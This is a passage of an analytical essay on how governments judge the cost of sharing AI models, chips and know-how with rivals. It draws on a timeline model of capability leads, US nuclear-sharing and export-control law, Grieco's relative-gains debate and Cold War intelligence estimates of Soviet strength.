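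In the GPT-5.5 example, the effect is small if Epoch's interval captures all the error. If the errors in Kimi K3's score follow a bell curve and the interval covers 90 percent of them, the expected narrowing is only about four days longer than the estimate that ignores them. But the interval doesn't account for error from leaked questions, poor elicitation or unreleased Chinese models. If the real error were twice as large, the expected narrowing would be 1.7 months instead of 1.1.

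So officials who estimate that a transfer narrows the lead by two months, when the middle case is one month, are not necessarily biased. A critic who later learned that R had been 16 could accuse them of doubling the true figure. Over many such decisions, however, the officials' estimates would be right on average and the critic's would be too low. Officials who expected the worst case of five months would be overestimating the loss. The outcome of a single decision isn't enough to tell whether the officials who made it were overestimating.

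### Temporary and lasting narrowing

A finished model loses its value to the rival as the rival improves on its own. Suppose that without any transfer the rival progresses as fast as the leader and stays eight months behind. It would then reach 20 on its own in four months, and from that point S adds nothing to what the rival would have had anyway.

Sharing know-how can affect the lead differently from sharing a finished model. A better training method might make each of the rival's later models stronger by the same amount, or it might speed up the rival's progress. The table compares the finished model with a method that moves the rival forward two months at every stage and with one that makes the rival progress 10 percent faster.

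| Months after transfer | Leader | Rival without transfer | Narrowing: finished model | Narrowing: two-month method | Narrowing: 10% faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 28 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 36 | 28 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 48 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 2.4 |

On the day of the transfer, the finished model narrows the lead the most of the three, and faster progress does not narrow it at all. After two years the order is reversed, so a government that looked only at the first day would misjudge which transfer narrows the lead most. The table also slightly overstates how much the alternatives to the finished model narrow the lead at the start, because a laboratory has to train a new model before a new method helps it.

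The division between models and know-how is not strict. If the rival would have discovered a shared method a year later anyway, most of the narrowing ends after that year, and the rest comes from what the rival built on the method in the meantime. A finished model can also give the rival a permanent gain, because the rival can train its next model on the shared model's answers or use the shared model to write code for its own research.

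A transfer may also slow the rival's own work. France's nuclear program is an example of the choice between supplying a rival and leaving it to develop its own capability. In April 1960, John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, met French atomic officials in Paris. According to the State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960), Bertrand Goldschmidt asked whether France was any more likely to get enriched uranium for weapons than information on how to make them, and stressed how much France's own enrichment plant would cost. McCone thought it possible to treat uranium and weapons information differently, but he promised nothing.

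France had already spent large sums on the plant, but the heaviest commitments were not due until late that year. American uranium might therefore have led France to delay or shrink the plant. France would have had more material for weapons at first but perhaps less ability to produce its own later. The effects of sharing design information would have been harder to undo, because France could have used the information in every later weapon.

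The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes documents which partly confirm that American officials eventually helped French weapon designers by giving them "negative guidance", which steered them away from ideas that would not work. Such guidance saves the recipient the time it would have spent on failures, even though it contains no blueprint. An AI researcher who tells a foreign colleague which training runs failed provides the same kind of help.

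### Imperfect use and the leader's own gain

The basic formula assumes that the rival gets full use out of S and that the leader gets nothing in return. Relaxing both assumptions gives:

net narrowing = a × (S − R) − g

Here a is the share of the model's advantage that the rival can use, and g is the leader's own gain in months. As before, S − R counts as zero if R is above S. With S at 20, R at 16, a at one half and g at one month, the net narrowing is one month instead of four. If the leader gained more than two months from the deal, its lead would grow.

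A rival might not get the full benefit of a shared model because it has too few chips to run the model for many users, or because its army distrusts foreign software. Know-how is even harder to absorb, since a method that works in one laboratory may depend on data, equipment and habits that another lacks.

A rival that is far behind has the most to learn but may be the least able to use it. For example, with S at 20, a rival at 8 that could use a quarter of S's advantage would gain three months. A rival at 14 that could use three-quarters would gain 4.5 months, and one at 18 that could use nine-tenths would gain 1.8. These fractions are invented, but if rivals can use a larger share as they get closer to S in this way, a transfer narrows the lead most when the recipient is moderately behind.

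The leader can gain from revenue, from what the recipient reports about the technology, or from an exchange in which both sides contribute. When President Eisenhower approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with Britain, he noted that it would allow the two countries to work together as needed to improve the capabilities of both (Eisenhower, 1958, *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom for Cooperation*).

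A leader can also use the terms of a transfer to secure a benefit for itself. The nuclear agreement that the United States and France signed in 1961 required each country to let the other use, without charge, any invention it made because of information received under the agreement (hearing record, Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France*, 1961). A government that shared AI weights could ask for the same right to whatever the recipient learned from them, though it would have trouble checking that the recipient had reported everything.

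Leaving out *a* makes a transfer seem to narrow the lead more than it does, and so does leaving out *g* if the leader gains at all. A government that counts only *S* − *R* will therefore tend to overestimate how much the lead narrows immediately, even if its tests are perfect. But it will underestimate how much the lead narrows in the long run if it ignores know-how that the rival can keep using.

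### "Substantial progress" in nuclear law

Several rules in American law make sharing depend on what the recipient already has. Officials applying them don't have to estimate how many months a transfer would take off the lead, but they still have to make some judgment about the recipient's position.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted the sharing of nuclear weapons information even with Britain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*. Congress loosened the law on 2 July 1958. The amended law, codified in the U.S. Code as *Access to Restricted Data*, lets the president authorize an exchange of secret weapons data with another country only if that country has made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" and the data is necessary to improve its ability to design, develop or make such weapons.

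On the timeline, the recipient's position (R) must be above some minimum, and the position of what the leader shares (S) must be above R. The second condition means that a transfer must narrow the lead to pass the law's test. The minimum for R limits how much it can narrow the lead. If that minimum were 15 and the leader shared something at 20, the recipient could gain at most five months.

The U.S. Code has almost the opposite rule for other non-nuclear parts of weapon systems, such as delivery equipment that reveals secret atomic information. The United States may transfer them only if they will not contribute significantly to the recipient's ability to design or make atomic weapons. Officials therefore have to judge how much the transfer would narrow the lead, and that amount has to be close to zero. The recipient does not need to have made any progress of its own.

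Both rules were designed for allies and apply only while the other country contributes to a common defense with the United States. The president must also find that the transfer creates no unreasonable risk to American security. The main American concern about France was that more allies would acquire independent nuclear forces, not that France would overtake the United States.

Britain, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, met the minimum at once. On 3 July 1958, one day after the amendment, Eisenhower noted that Britain had made substantial progress and approved the agreement. The two countries signed it the same day, and it allowed them to exchange detailed weapon information, according to an official history archived by ICAAD, a human rights organization. Within a year, the United States had made more restricted agreements with six other allies.

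France did not qualify. At the Paris meeting in April 1960, a French official asked McCone how his country's two nuclear tests would affect its eligibility. McCone replied that, under the statute and the congressional committee's report on it, France could not be judged to have made enough progress. The French also asked whether the United States would like to send a mission to examine their progress, but McCone saw no advantage in doing so for the time being.

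A country normally has reasons to hide its most sensitive military work, but under that offer France stood to gain by showing how advanced its work was. If the United States made AI sharing depend on substantial progress, a rival that wanted the transfer would likewise have a reason to cite its most flattering test results. American officials would then tend to set R too high and underestimate how much the transfer would narrow the lead.

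A minimum also applies equally to very different recipients. The 1961 agreement gave France essentially the same terms as West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, although France had already tested nuclear weapons. At the hearing, Senator John Pastore asked whether the shared information would help France design or build them. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department answered that the United States would share nothing that would substantially help France do so.

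McCone's suggestion about uranium also fits poorly with the statute. Under the U.S. Code, a recipient must have made the same substantial progress to get nuclear material for use in weapons as to get design data. The law therefore does not distinguish a supply that the recipient uses up from knowledge that it keeps, though their long-run effects can be very different.

### Foreign availability in export law

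The US government has less reason to block an export if the buyer can get an equally good product elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a formal procedure for deciding whether the buyer can. The regulation, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Criteria*, requires that the item be available in fact, come from a non-US source, exist in sufficient quantity and be of comparable quality.

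BIS collects evidence from the claimant, industry and other departments, and the Secretary of Commerce decides. Under federal regulations (eCFR), if the Secretary finds that an item is available abroad, the Secretary either lifts the national security control on it or approves the license in question if there is no foreign policy reason to refuse it. The president can override this for national security reasons.

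In the timeline model, R here means the best thing the rival can obtain, whether or not the rival made it. If R is at least as high as S, selling doesn't narrow the lead, and the leader gives up nothing. The timeline doesn't show the requirement of sufficient quantity. A Chinese chip as good as Nvidia's H200 would not make the H200 available in this sense if its manufacturer could produce only a small number.

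Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so its supply is not limited. If a company wants to export an American model and a Chinese developer has already published a competing open-weight one, the only question left to dispute is whether the Chinese model is as good. Answering it involves all the problems of measuring a capability gap, and the exporter has a commercial interest in finding that the two models are equal.

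The rule is strict when officials are uncertain. If S is 17 and R is equally likely to be 12, 16 or 20, the chance that the rival already has something comparable is only one in three. Officials could not honestly certify availability, even though the expected narrowing is just two months. A rule based on the expected narrowing could allow the sale.

The procedure's current force is less clear than its wording suggests. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which was current in June 2026, limits the procedure to items that the government controls for national security reasons. The procedure also rests on the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018.

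### Model weights in the AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which covered advanced chips and AI models. It restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models and took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025).

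The rule exempted published weights and some closed ones. A closed model's weights fell outside the control if the developer had trained it with less computing than the most advanced published model had needed. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow* that this let the threshold rise as developers published stronger open models. BIS did not have to reassess it each time.

The reasoning resembles that behind foreign availability, because a rival gains little from a closed model if it can download a better one. But the published model did not have to be foreign. If either Meta or a Chinese company had published a larger model than any before it, American companies could have exported the weights of smaller closed models.

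The exemption was weak because it compared the computing used to train models rather than their abilities. Suppose the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and sits at 16 on the timeline. An American company with better methods might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model that sits at 20. The rule would have exempted the closed model, although getting it would have moved a rival whose best model was the open one forward by four months. The rule would also have controlled a closed model that took 4 × 10^26 operations but reached only 14, even though that model would not have advanced the same rival at all.

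An advantage of measuring models by computing is that the result doesn't depend on which tests officials choose. But companies still had to know how much computing a competitor's open model had used. ArentFox Schiff noted that companies could classify their own models with the help of BIS guidance or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. They could also ask BIS to decide.

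The exemption had little chance to be tested. In May 2025 BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reported. BIS also said it would issue a replacement. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing uses a fixed limit of 12 million units of processing performance. The limit does not rise when Chinese companies get better chips of their own, so if BIS wants it to reflect what China already has, officials will have to measure that and change the limit themselves.

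## When a narrower lead outweighs the benefit of sharing

A government that knows how many months a transfer would take off its lead still has to decide whether the benefits are worth that loss. Political scientists debated this kind of decision in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly in the context of trade and military alliances. One of them reduced it to a short formula, which helps show when an error in measuring AI capability changes a decision.

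### Grieco's formula

In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists argued that states can cooperate without a world government if international institutions discourage cheating. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied that cheating is only part of the problem. Even if both sides keep every promise, one may gain more and later use that advantage against the other. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that all of them fear others will gain on them, though some may also want to get as far ahead as possible.

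Grieco expressed the idea as:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what the state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, and U is the overall value of the deal to the state. The coefficient k is the state's sensitivity to the difference between V and W. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. V and W have to be in the same unit, which is difficult when one side gets money and the other gets a better AI model.

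Suppose a deal gives the leader 4 and the rival 6. Then U = 4 − 2k, so sharing is worthwhile for the leader if k is below 2. If the leader wrongly believes the rival would gain 8, it calculates U = 4 − 4k and concludes that k must be below 1. More generally, when the rival's gain W exceeds the leader's gain V, sharing is worthwhile only if k is below V / (W − V).

| Sensitivity k | Value of the deal if W is 6 | Value if the leader believes W is 8 | Effect of the error |
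|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | None, it shares |
| 1.5 | 1 | −2 | It refuses a deal worth accepting |
| 3 | −2 | −8 | None, it refuses |

Officials who overestimate how much a transfer will narrow the lead will also overestimate W. Say each month of narrowing is worth 1 to the rival, and the deal also gives it 2 in other benefits, such as a lower risk of accidents. If the transfer narrows the lead by four months, W is 6. If poor elicitation of the rival's model leads officials to expect six months of narrowing, they will put W at 8. Easy or leaked tests can cause the opposite error. Officials who believe W is 6 when it is really 8 will accept a bad deal if their k is between 1 and 2.

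The same error matters more when the two sides gain nearly equal amounts. With V at 4 and W at 4.5, sharing is worthwhile until k reaches 8. If W is 5, it is worthwhile only until k reaches 4. That half-unit difference in W is easily within the error of any estimate of what a foreign country would do with an AI model.

### Payments and alternatives

A partner that would gain more can pay some of that gain to the other. Grieco mentions the subsidies that Italy and Ireland received for joining the European Monetary System, and Sweden's offer to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank, which helped attract Norway to a proposed economic union. In the AI example, a payment of 1 from the rival to the leader would give both sides 5, and k would no longer matter. But a leader that believes W is 8 will ask for 2. The leader would then actually get 6 and the rival 4, and the rival may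 refuse because it is sensitive to relative gains too. An overestimate can therefore prevent a deal even when both governments are willing to bargain.

Robert Lieshout criticized the formula for leaving out what happens if the state refuses. His *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) gives the example of a state that faces destruction by a common enemy and will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The point applies to AI because the leader's situation can change after it refuses. If refusing would leave the leader 2 worse off, perhaps because the rival would go on running badly controlled models, sharing in the first example would be worthwhile until k reached 3 instead of 2. W also has to exclude anything the rival would get without the deal. If the rival would get half of its 6 from another supplier anyway, the transfer gives it only 3, which is less than the leader's 4,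 so the leader should accept whatever its sensitivity.

Lieshout's other objection is that the formula doesn't match Grieco's own description of how states behave. Grieco wrote that a state will turn down, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining relatively more. Lieshout takes a deal that gives one state 25 and its partner 60. The state should refuse under the verbal rule, but with k at 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. He concludes that the formula doesn't adequately express the realist view. He may be right, but the formula is more useful for a sharing decision, because the verbal rule would forbid almost any transfer from a leader to a rival and leave nothing to estimate except who gained more.

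### What determines sensitivity

In Grieco's account, k depends on how much one state has to fear from the other. He compares it to a coefficient for one state's fear of another in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races. States that are confident they will never fight each other, such as Canada and the United States, have little reason to worry about a gap in gains. But Lieshout notes that Grieco insists k is always above zero, even between allies.

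This fear comes partly from uncertainty about what the other state will want and do later. Grieco quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that each side's uncertainty is enough to make cooperation fail, even if neither has bad intentions now. A friendly government can lose power, and a country that buys chips for medical research can use them for something else.

Officials can know a rival's capability very well and still be unsure of its intentions. For example, they can learn from a test that a Chinese model is four months behind an American one without learning what the Chinese government would do if it closed that gap. Officials can also be confident of a country's intentions while being unsure of its capability. In 1958 the United States did not need a precise estimate of Britain's progress on nuclear weapons, because it did not expect Britain to use American data against it.

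Officials who mix up the two kinds of uncertainty can count their distrust of the rival twice. Suppose that W is 6 and that officials distrust the rival enough to set k at 1.5. The deal is then worth 1, and they should accept it. If they also raise W to 8 as a precaution, they will reject it, even though k already accounted for their distrust and they had learned nothing about the rival's models that justified raising W.

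The size of the lead and k aren't completely independent, though. Lieshout argues that states are less sensitive to gaps in gains when their capabilities are very unequal, which would mean that k is lower for a leader far ahead than for one barely ahead. If so, a mistaken estimate of the lead also changes k, and a government that overestimates its lead will worry too little about what the rival gains.

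Scholars also disagree about which subjects make states worry about relative gains. According to Grieco's notes, Charles Lipson expected this concern only in security matters, while Robert Keohane expected it only for goods such as status, where one state's rank depends on another's. Grieco thought the concern was much more general. He expected cooperation to be especially difficult when gains spill over from one field to another, such as from industry to the military, according to a blogger's notes on *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (2021). Advanced AI would raise this concern on all three views, since a single model can write commercial software and attack networks, and governments openly talk about being first.

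### Replies from Powell and Snidal

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell (1991) argues that states' concern for relative gains comes from their situation rather than from an inherent preference. In his model, states want only to maximize their own gains, but one may be able to use force against the other. If the expected losses from fighting are small enough to make it a real option, a state will turn down a deal that gives its partner more, because the partner could use the advantage to take something from it later. If those losses are too large, the states can accept the same unequal deal.

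An example much simpler than Powell's model shows the reasoning. The leader gains 4 from a deal and the rival gains 6. The extra 2 makes the rival strong enough to take 5 from the leader. If the rival would lose 7 to gain that 5, it will leave the leader alone, and the leader will keep its 4. If the rival would lose only 1, it will attack, and the leader will end up at −1. The leader should refuse the deal only in the second case, although in both it cares only about its own gain. Someone who saw it refuse and applied Grieco's formula would conclude that the leader's k was above 2.

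Powell's reply suggests asking what a rival could do with a particular transfer. A model that is good at breaking into computers is a clear example of a gain one state can use against another, because such attacks take few resources and fall short of war. A method for keeping people in control of a model is much harder to use against anyone. The same two governments could therefore sensibly behave as if k were high when negotiating over model weights and low when negotiating over safety methods.

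In a 2024 blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, the political scientist Steven Miller goes further and calls the whole debate misdirected. He draws on Powell's comparison with economics, where a monopoly and one of a thousand sellers both seek profit but behave differently because their markets differ. Miller argues that scholars should likewise explain why states are concerned about relative gains, for example by asking whether weapons at the time favor attack or defense, rather than assume a level of concern and use it to explain why states fail to cooperate.

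In a reply also from 1991, Duncan Snidal argued that the number of states matters. When there are only two, one state's relative gain is the other's relative loss, but when there are more, a state that refuses a profitable deal also loses the chance to gain on countries outside it. Suppose the leader compares its gain of 4 with the average gain of all the other states. That average is 6 if the rival is the only other state, but it drops to 3 if there is a third state that gains nothing, which puts the leader ahead.

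This helps less if the leader fears one state far more than the rest. If the rival counts for 90 percent of the comparison and the third state for 10 percent, the weighted average is 5.4. Sharing is then worthwhile until k reaches about 2.9, compared with 2 when there are only two states. American officials describe AI as a race against China in particular, so Snidal's reply probably weakens their concern only a little. The reply is stronger for countries such as Britain or India, which have several competitors at a similar level.

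Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in 1993 in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it. He called Powell's model constructive but said that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity. Powell defended his approach, and Snidal added another proof of his result.

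Grieco's criticism of Powell has some force for AI. A rival with better AI models could win export customers or drive a harder bargain over trade, and a leader might worry about this even if war were unthinkable. But that worry also depends on what the rival can do with its gain, so it fits Powell's general approach once his model includes more than fighting. The exchange settled little about how large k is in practice, because all three were arguing mainly about theoretical models, which can't measure how much the American government fears a Chinese gain in 2026.

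### When a state fears losing the lead altogether

Grieco's formula gives every unit of the rival's gain the same weight. A government may instead care mainly about staying ahead. It would then hardly mind its lead shrinking from eight months to six, but would see going from one month ahead to one month behind as a disaster.

The usual argument for cooperation is weaker in this case. Political scientists often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither cheated. In Miller's version, each player loses 5 per round if both cheat and 1 if both cooperate. Over three rounds, those losses add up to 15 and 3, so cooperation looks well worth the risk. But Miller points out that if one player can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no later rounds. If losing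 the lead in AI were permanent, the leader could not count on later benefits to make up for one bad deal.

Suppose a chip sale moves the rival forward by two months. If the lead is known to be six months, the leader is still four months ahead after the sale, and a government that cares only about staying ahead loses nothing. Now suppose the lead is equally likely to be one, six or eleven months. The average lead is still six months before the sale and four after, but there is a one-in-three chance that the true lead is one month and the sale puts the rival ahead.

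The chance depends on how the possible leads are distributed. If they follow a bell curve with the same average and spread, the supposed leader has a 7 percent chance of being behind before the sale and a 16 percent chance after it. The sale therefore adds only 9 percentage points, much less than one in three.

Uncertainty can also make a transfer look safer. If the rival is known to be one month behind, a transfer that advances it by two months will put it ahead. If the rival is equally likely to be four months ahead, one month behind or six months behind, the same transfer has only a one-in-three chance of changing who is first. In the first case the rival was already ahead, and in the last it stays behind.

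The risk of being overtaken also depends on what the leader shares. Chips and know-how can push a rival past the leader because they improve whatever the rival already has, while the weights of an older model directly bring the rival only up to that model's level. A government that fears losing first place should therefore worry less about sharing last year's model than about a chip sale that narrows the lead by the same number of months, at least until the rival learns to build on the model.

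Most estimates for 2026 put the American lead in general capability at four to eight months, so the United States would still be ahead after a transfer that cut its lead by two months. If Zhang Yaqin's estimate of two to three months is right, the same transfer would erase most or all of the lead. That figure has weaker support, but a government that regards losing first place as a catastrophe can't ignore it entirely.

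### What better measurement can change

Suppose sharing is worth 4 to the leader and losing its lead would do it 30 worth of harm. The lead is again equally likely to be one, six or eleven months. A transfer that shortens it by two months has a one-in-three chance of erasing it, for an expected loss of 10, so the leader refuses. If a reliable test could first show the true lead, the leader would share in two cases out of three and gain 2.7 on average. If losing the lead would do only 9 worth of harm, the leader would share without any test, for an expected gain of 1. The test would again raise this to 2.7, but by stopping the transfer when the lead was only one month. Better measurement can therefore increase or reduce sharing, depending on what the leader would have done without it.

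Its value falls as the feared loss grows, and Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away implies a very large loss. If that loss exceeded 400 in this example, even a test that left a 1 percent chance of losing the lead would not justify a deal worth 4. But if the lead were certain to survive, a government that cared only about first place should accept the deal, however much it feared coming second. A government with a high k would still refuse, because it objects to the rival's gain no matter how far behind the rival is.

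In that last case, the quality of the estimate hardly matters. With k at 3, correcting W from 8 to 6 changes the value of the first deal from −8 to −2, and the leader still refuses. The leader would agree only if the rival paid for part of what it gained, or if the two sides chose to share something the rival could not easily use against the leader.

Some objections to cooperation are about a country's own losses, not its rival's gains. Trump's complaint that working with Xi on AI governance would hold back American companies is one example. In Grieco's terms it is a claim about V, so measuring the gap with China more accurately would not address it.

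## Whether governments overestimate what they give away

Governments overestimate what they give away if transfers narrow the capability gap less, on average, than officials expected. Testing this would require comparing the expected and actual effects of many transfers, and there appears to be no such study for AI. Before approving or refusing a transfer, governments rarely publish an estimate of how many months it would take off the gap, and the large AI transfers so far are few and recent. The best historical evidence comes from Cold War intelligence, but most of it concerns how strong the Soviet Union was rather than how much transfers helped it.

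### Why the claim is hard to test

Even a researcher who had the officials' estimates would struggle to determine how much a transfer actually narrowed the gap. That requires comparing where the rival ends up with where it would have been without the transfer, and nobody can observe the latter.

Refusals make it even harder to tell whether governments overestimate what they give away. Suppose every proposed transfer would narrow the lead by four months, and officials are equally likely to estimate two, four or six. Their estimates are right on average. But if they approve only transfers that they expect to narrow the lead by three months or less, they will approve only the ones they put at two. A researcher who studied the completed transfers would find that officials expected to lose two months and lost four, and would wrongly conclude that governments underestimate. The refused transfers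 have an average estimate of five months, so a critic who looked only at refusals would wrongly conclude that governments overestimate.

### Cold War estimates of Soviet strength

In the 1950s, American intelligence agencies estimated the size of Soviet forces that they could barely see. At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that this gave the impression of at least 20 aircraft, from which analysts could infer a total of up to 40. The agencies later projected a force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's military analysis. By 1958, closer study of Soviet factories and photographs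 from U-2 spy planes had deflated fears of a "bomber gap".

The "missile gap" followed, though the agencies' early estimates were about right. Until March 1957, they expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to enter service in 1960 or 1961. After the Soviet Union tested such a missile in August and launched Sputnik in October, analysts brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959, in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction". In December they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

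The agencies had little to count, so they based their estimates partly on how many missiles they thought Soviet planners would want. In February 1960 they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles ready to launch would let the Soviet Union badly damage American bomber bases. They judged that it was not making the crash effort needed to build that many, and estimated that it would have 140 to 200 by mid-1961 (State Department, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*). Analysts then looked for launch sites in satellite photographs, and in September 1961 the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

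The same agencies also made large errors in the other direction:

| Subject | Date of estimate | Estimate | Later finding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | 1948–49 | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Rival too weak |
| Medium jet bombers | 1954–57 | About 700 by 1958, then level | More than twice as many by 1960 | Rival too weak |
| Heavy bombers | 1955–57 | 700–800 | At most 150, plus 50 tankers | Rival too strong |
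| Intercontinental missiles | December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 | Rival too strong |
| Intercontinental missiles | February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 | 4 | Rival too strong |
| Medium-range missile launchers | February 1960 | 250 by mid-1961, then level | 709 in mid-1964 | Rival too weak |

These are famous or well-documented cases, so their number doesn't show how often each error occurred. Garthoff lists other errors in both directions by American agencies, including overestimates of Soviet submarines and fighter interceptors in the mid-1950s, and underestimates of Soviet uranium production and, early in the decade, the size of the army. In the 1960s the agencies underestimated intercontinental missile launchers by about the same number as they had previously overestimated them, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*. The later error was a much smaller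 share of the total, because by then the Soviet Union had far more missiles.

In the 1950s the agencies overestimated bombers and missiles that could reach the United States and underestimated those that could reach only Europe and Asia. Garthoff attributes the underestimates largely to "mirror-imaging", the assumption that the other side shares one's own priorities. American planners cared most about intercontinental weapons, so they expected Soviet planners to do the same. But American bombers were based near Soviet borders, and the Soviet Union wanted weapons to attack them. An analyst who assumed that Chinese laboratories put as much effort into hacking ability as American ones do could similarly misjudge the Chinese models.

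The clearest underestimate was of Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb. In July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union had a bomb, and mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to Atomic Archive's text. Analysts repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, according to a CIA account. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes a paper that still gave the mid-1953 date after the test, three days before President Truman announced it. The institute says the analysts had failed to consider useful reports from CIA agents, including details of how factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making a metal needed to process uranium.

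### A rival's strength and the effect of a transfer

All these errors concern how strong the Soviet Union was or would become. Overestimating a rival's strength can lead a government to underestimate what it gives away, because a stronger rival has less to gain from a given piece of technology.

Suppose that in January 1949 an American official had considered giving the Soviet Union everything it needed to build an atomic bomb at once. Based on the US government's estimate, this would have brought the first Soviet bomb forward by about four and a half years, but the true figure was about eight months. The official would have overestimated how much the transfer would narrow the gap because the estimate understated Soviet capability. Soviet spies had also obtained American design information, so the Soviet Union already had some of what the official was considering giving away, without the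 official knowing.

The missile gap involved the opposite error. An official who believed in early 1960 that the Soviet Union would soon have up to 200 intercontinental missiles would have expected American missile know-how to add little to such a successful program. Soviet engineers were actually struggling with a bulky first model and had decided to wait for a better one, so the know-how might have helped them a great deal. The bomber and missile gaps are usually cited as examples of governments exaggerating a threat, but if they are evidence about transfers at all, they suggest that a government that overestimates its rival would underestimate what it was giving away.

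An exaggerated threat can still make a government refuse to share. An official who wrongly thinks the rival is close behind, or even ahead, has misjudged how much lead is left and will feel that any further loss, however small, is too risky.

Soviet computing is a closer parallel to AI, because Western governments had to decide which machines to sell. The United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee known as CoCom, and officials considering a license had to compare the computer with what the Soviet bloc could already make. But even an accurate estimate of the Soviet lag would not have been enough to predict how much a particular machine would shorten it, because that depended on whether the buyer used it to forecast the weather, design weapons or learn how to build copies.

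The effect of selling technology is hard to judge even in hindsight. In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc decided to base a family of computers on IBM's System/360, and people have argued ever since about whether this saved it years of work or held back its own designers. To test whether licensing officials overestimated the effect of computer sales, a historian would need their forecasts for individual sales and a later account of what each buyer did with the machine. No well-known study combines the two, so the Soviet computing lag can't settle the question.

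### Worst-case planning

Garthoff says that intelligence officers in the 1950s hedged toward the most plausible worst case. They reasoned that underestimating the threat could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance. He attributes the missile estimates mainly to this habit and the lack of good information.

The way officials presented the figures added to the problem. *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, notes that for years officials compared the number of missiles the Soviet Union *could* build with the number the United States *planned* to build. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates finally told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviet Union probably would do. During the supposed gap, the United States never had fewer intercontinental missiles deployed than the Soviet Union.

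Planning for the worst case isn't a mistake if everyone knows that the figure is a worst-case estimate. But it doesn't explain the underestimates that the same agencies made in the same years. For AI, the worst case also depends on the decision. A government preparing for a cyberattack should worry that the rival's models are better than they look, while a government considering sharing model weights should worry that they are worse, because then the rival would gain more. If an agency supplied the same high estimate of the rival's capability for both decisions, it would understate how much the rival could gain from the weights.

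Worst-case planning could also lead officials to overestimate how much a transfer would narrow the gap, if they forget that the rival may be unable to make full use of what it gets. This is probably the most plausible way for cautious planning to cause such an overestimate, although the Cold War estimates of bombers and missiles provide no evidence about it.

### The interests of agencies and companies

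The US Air Force operated bombers and intercontinental missiles, and it consistently gave the highest estimates of how many the Soviet Union had. In February 1960 it expected 640 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1963, when most other agencies expected 350 to 450. After the satellite photographs, it still estimated about 50 launchers, at least twice as many as the other agencies did. Politicians also had interests in the estimates. As a presidential candidate, John F. Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to those he heard from the Eisenhower administration, and the Arms Control Association argues that his party benefited from them.

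Self-interest doesn't fully explain the estimates. The State Department's intelligence office had no missiles to buy, yet it came close to the Air Force's figures for 1961. The Army and Navy gave the lowest and most accurate estimates, but they competed with the Air Force for money, so low estimates may have suited them as well. The Arms Control Association itself says it is difficult to reach firm conclusions about anyone's motives. A draft paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) defends the analysts on the grounds that their estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it.

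The rival may want the leader to misjudge the gap between them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why, he said the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. Similarly, a Chinese AI developer that exaggerated its progress would lead American officials to underestimate how much a shared model would help it.

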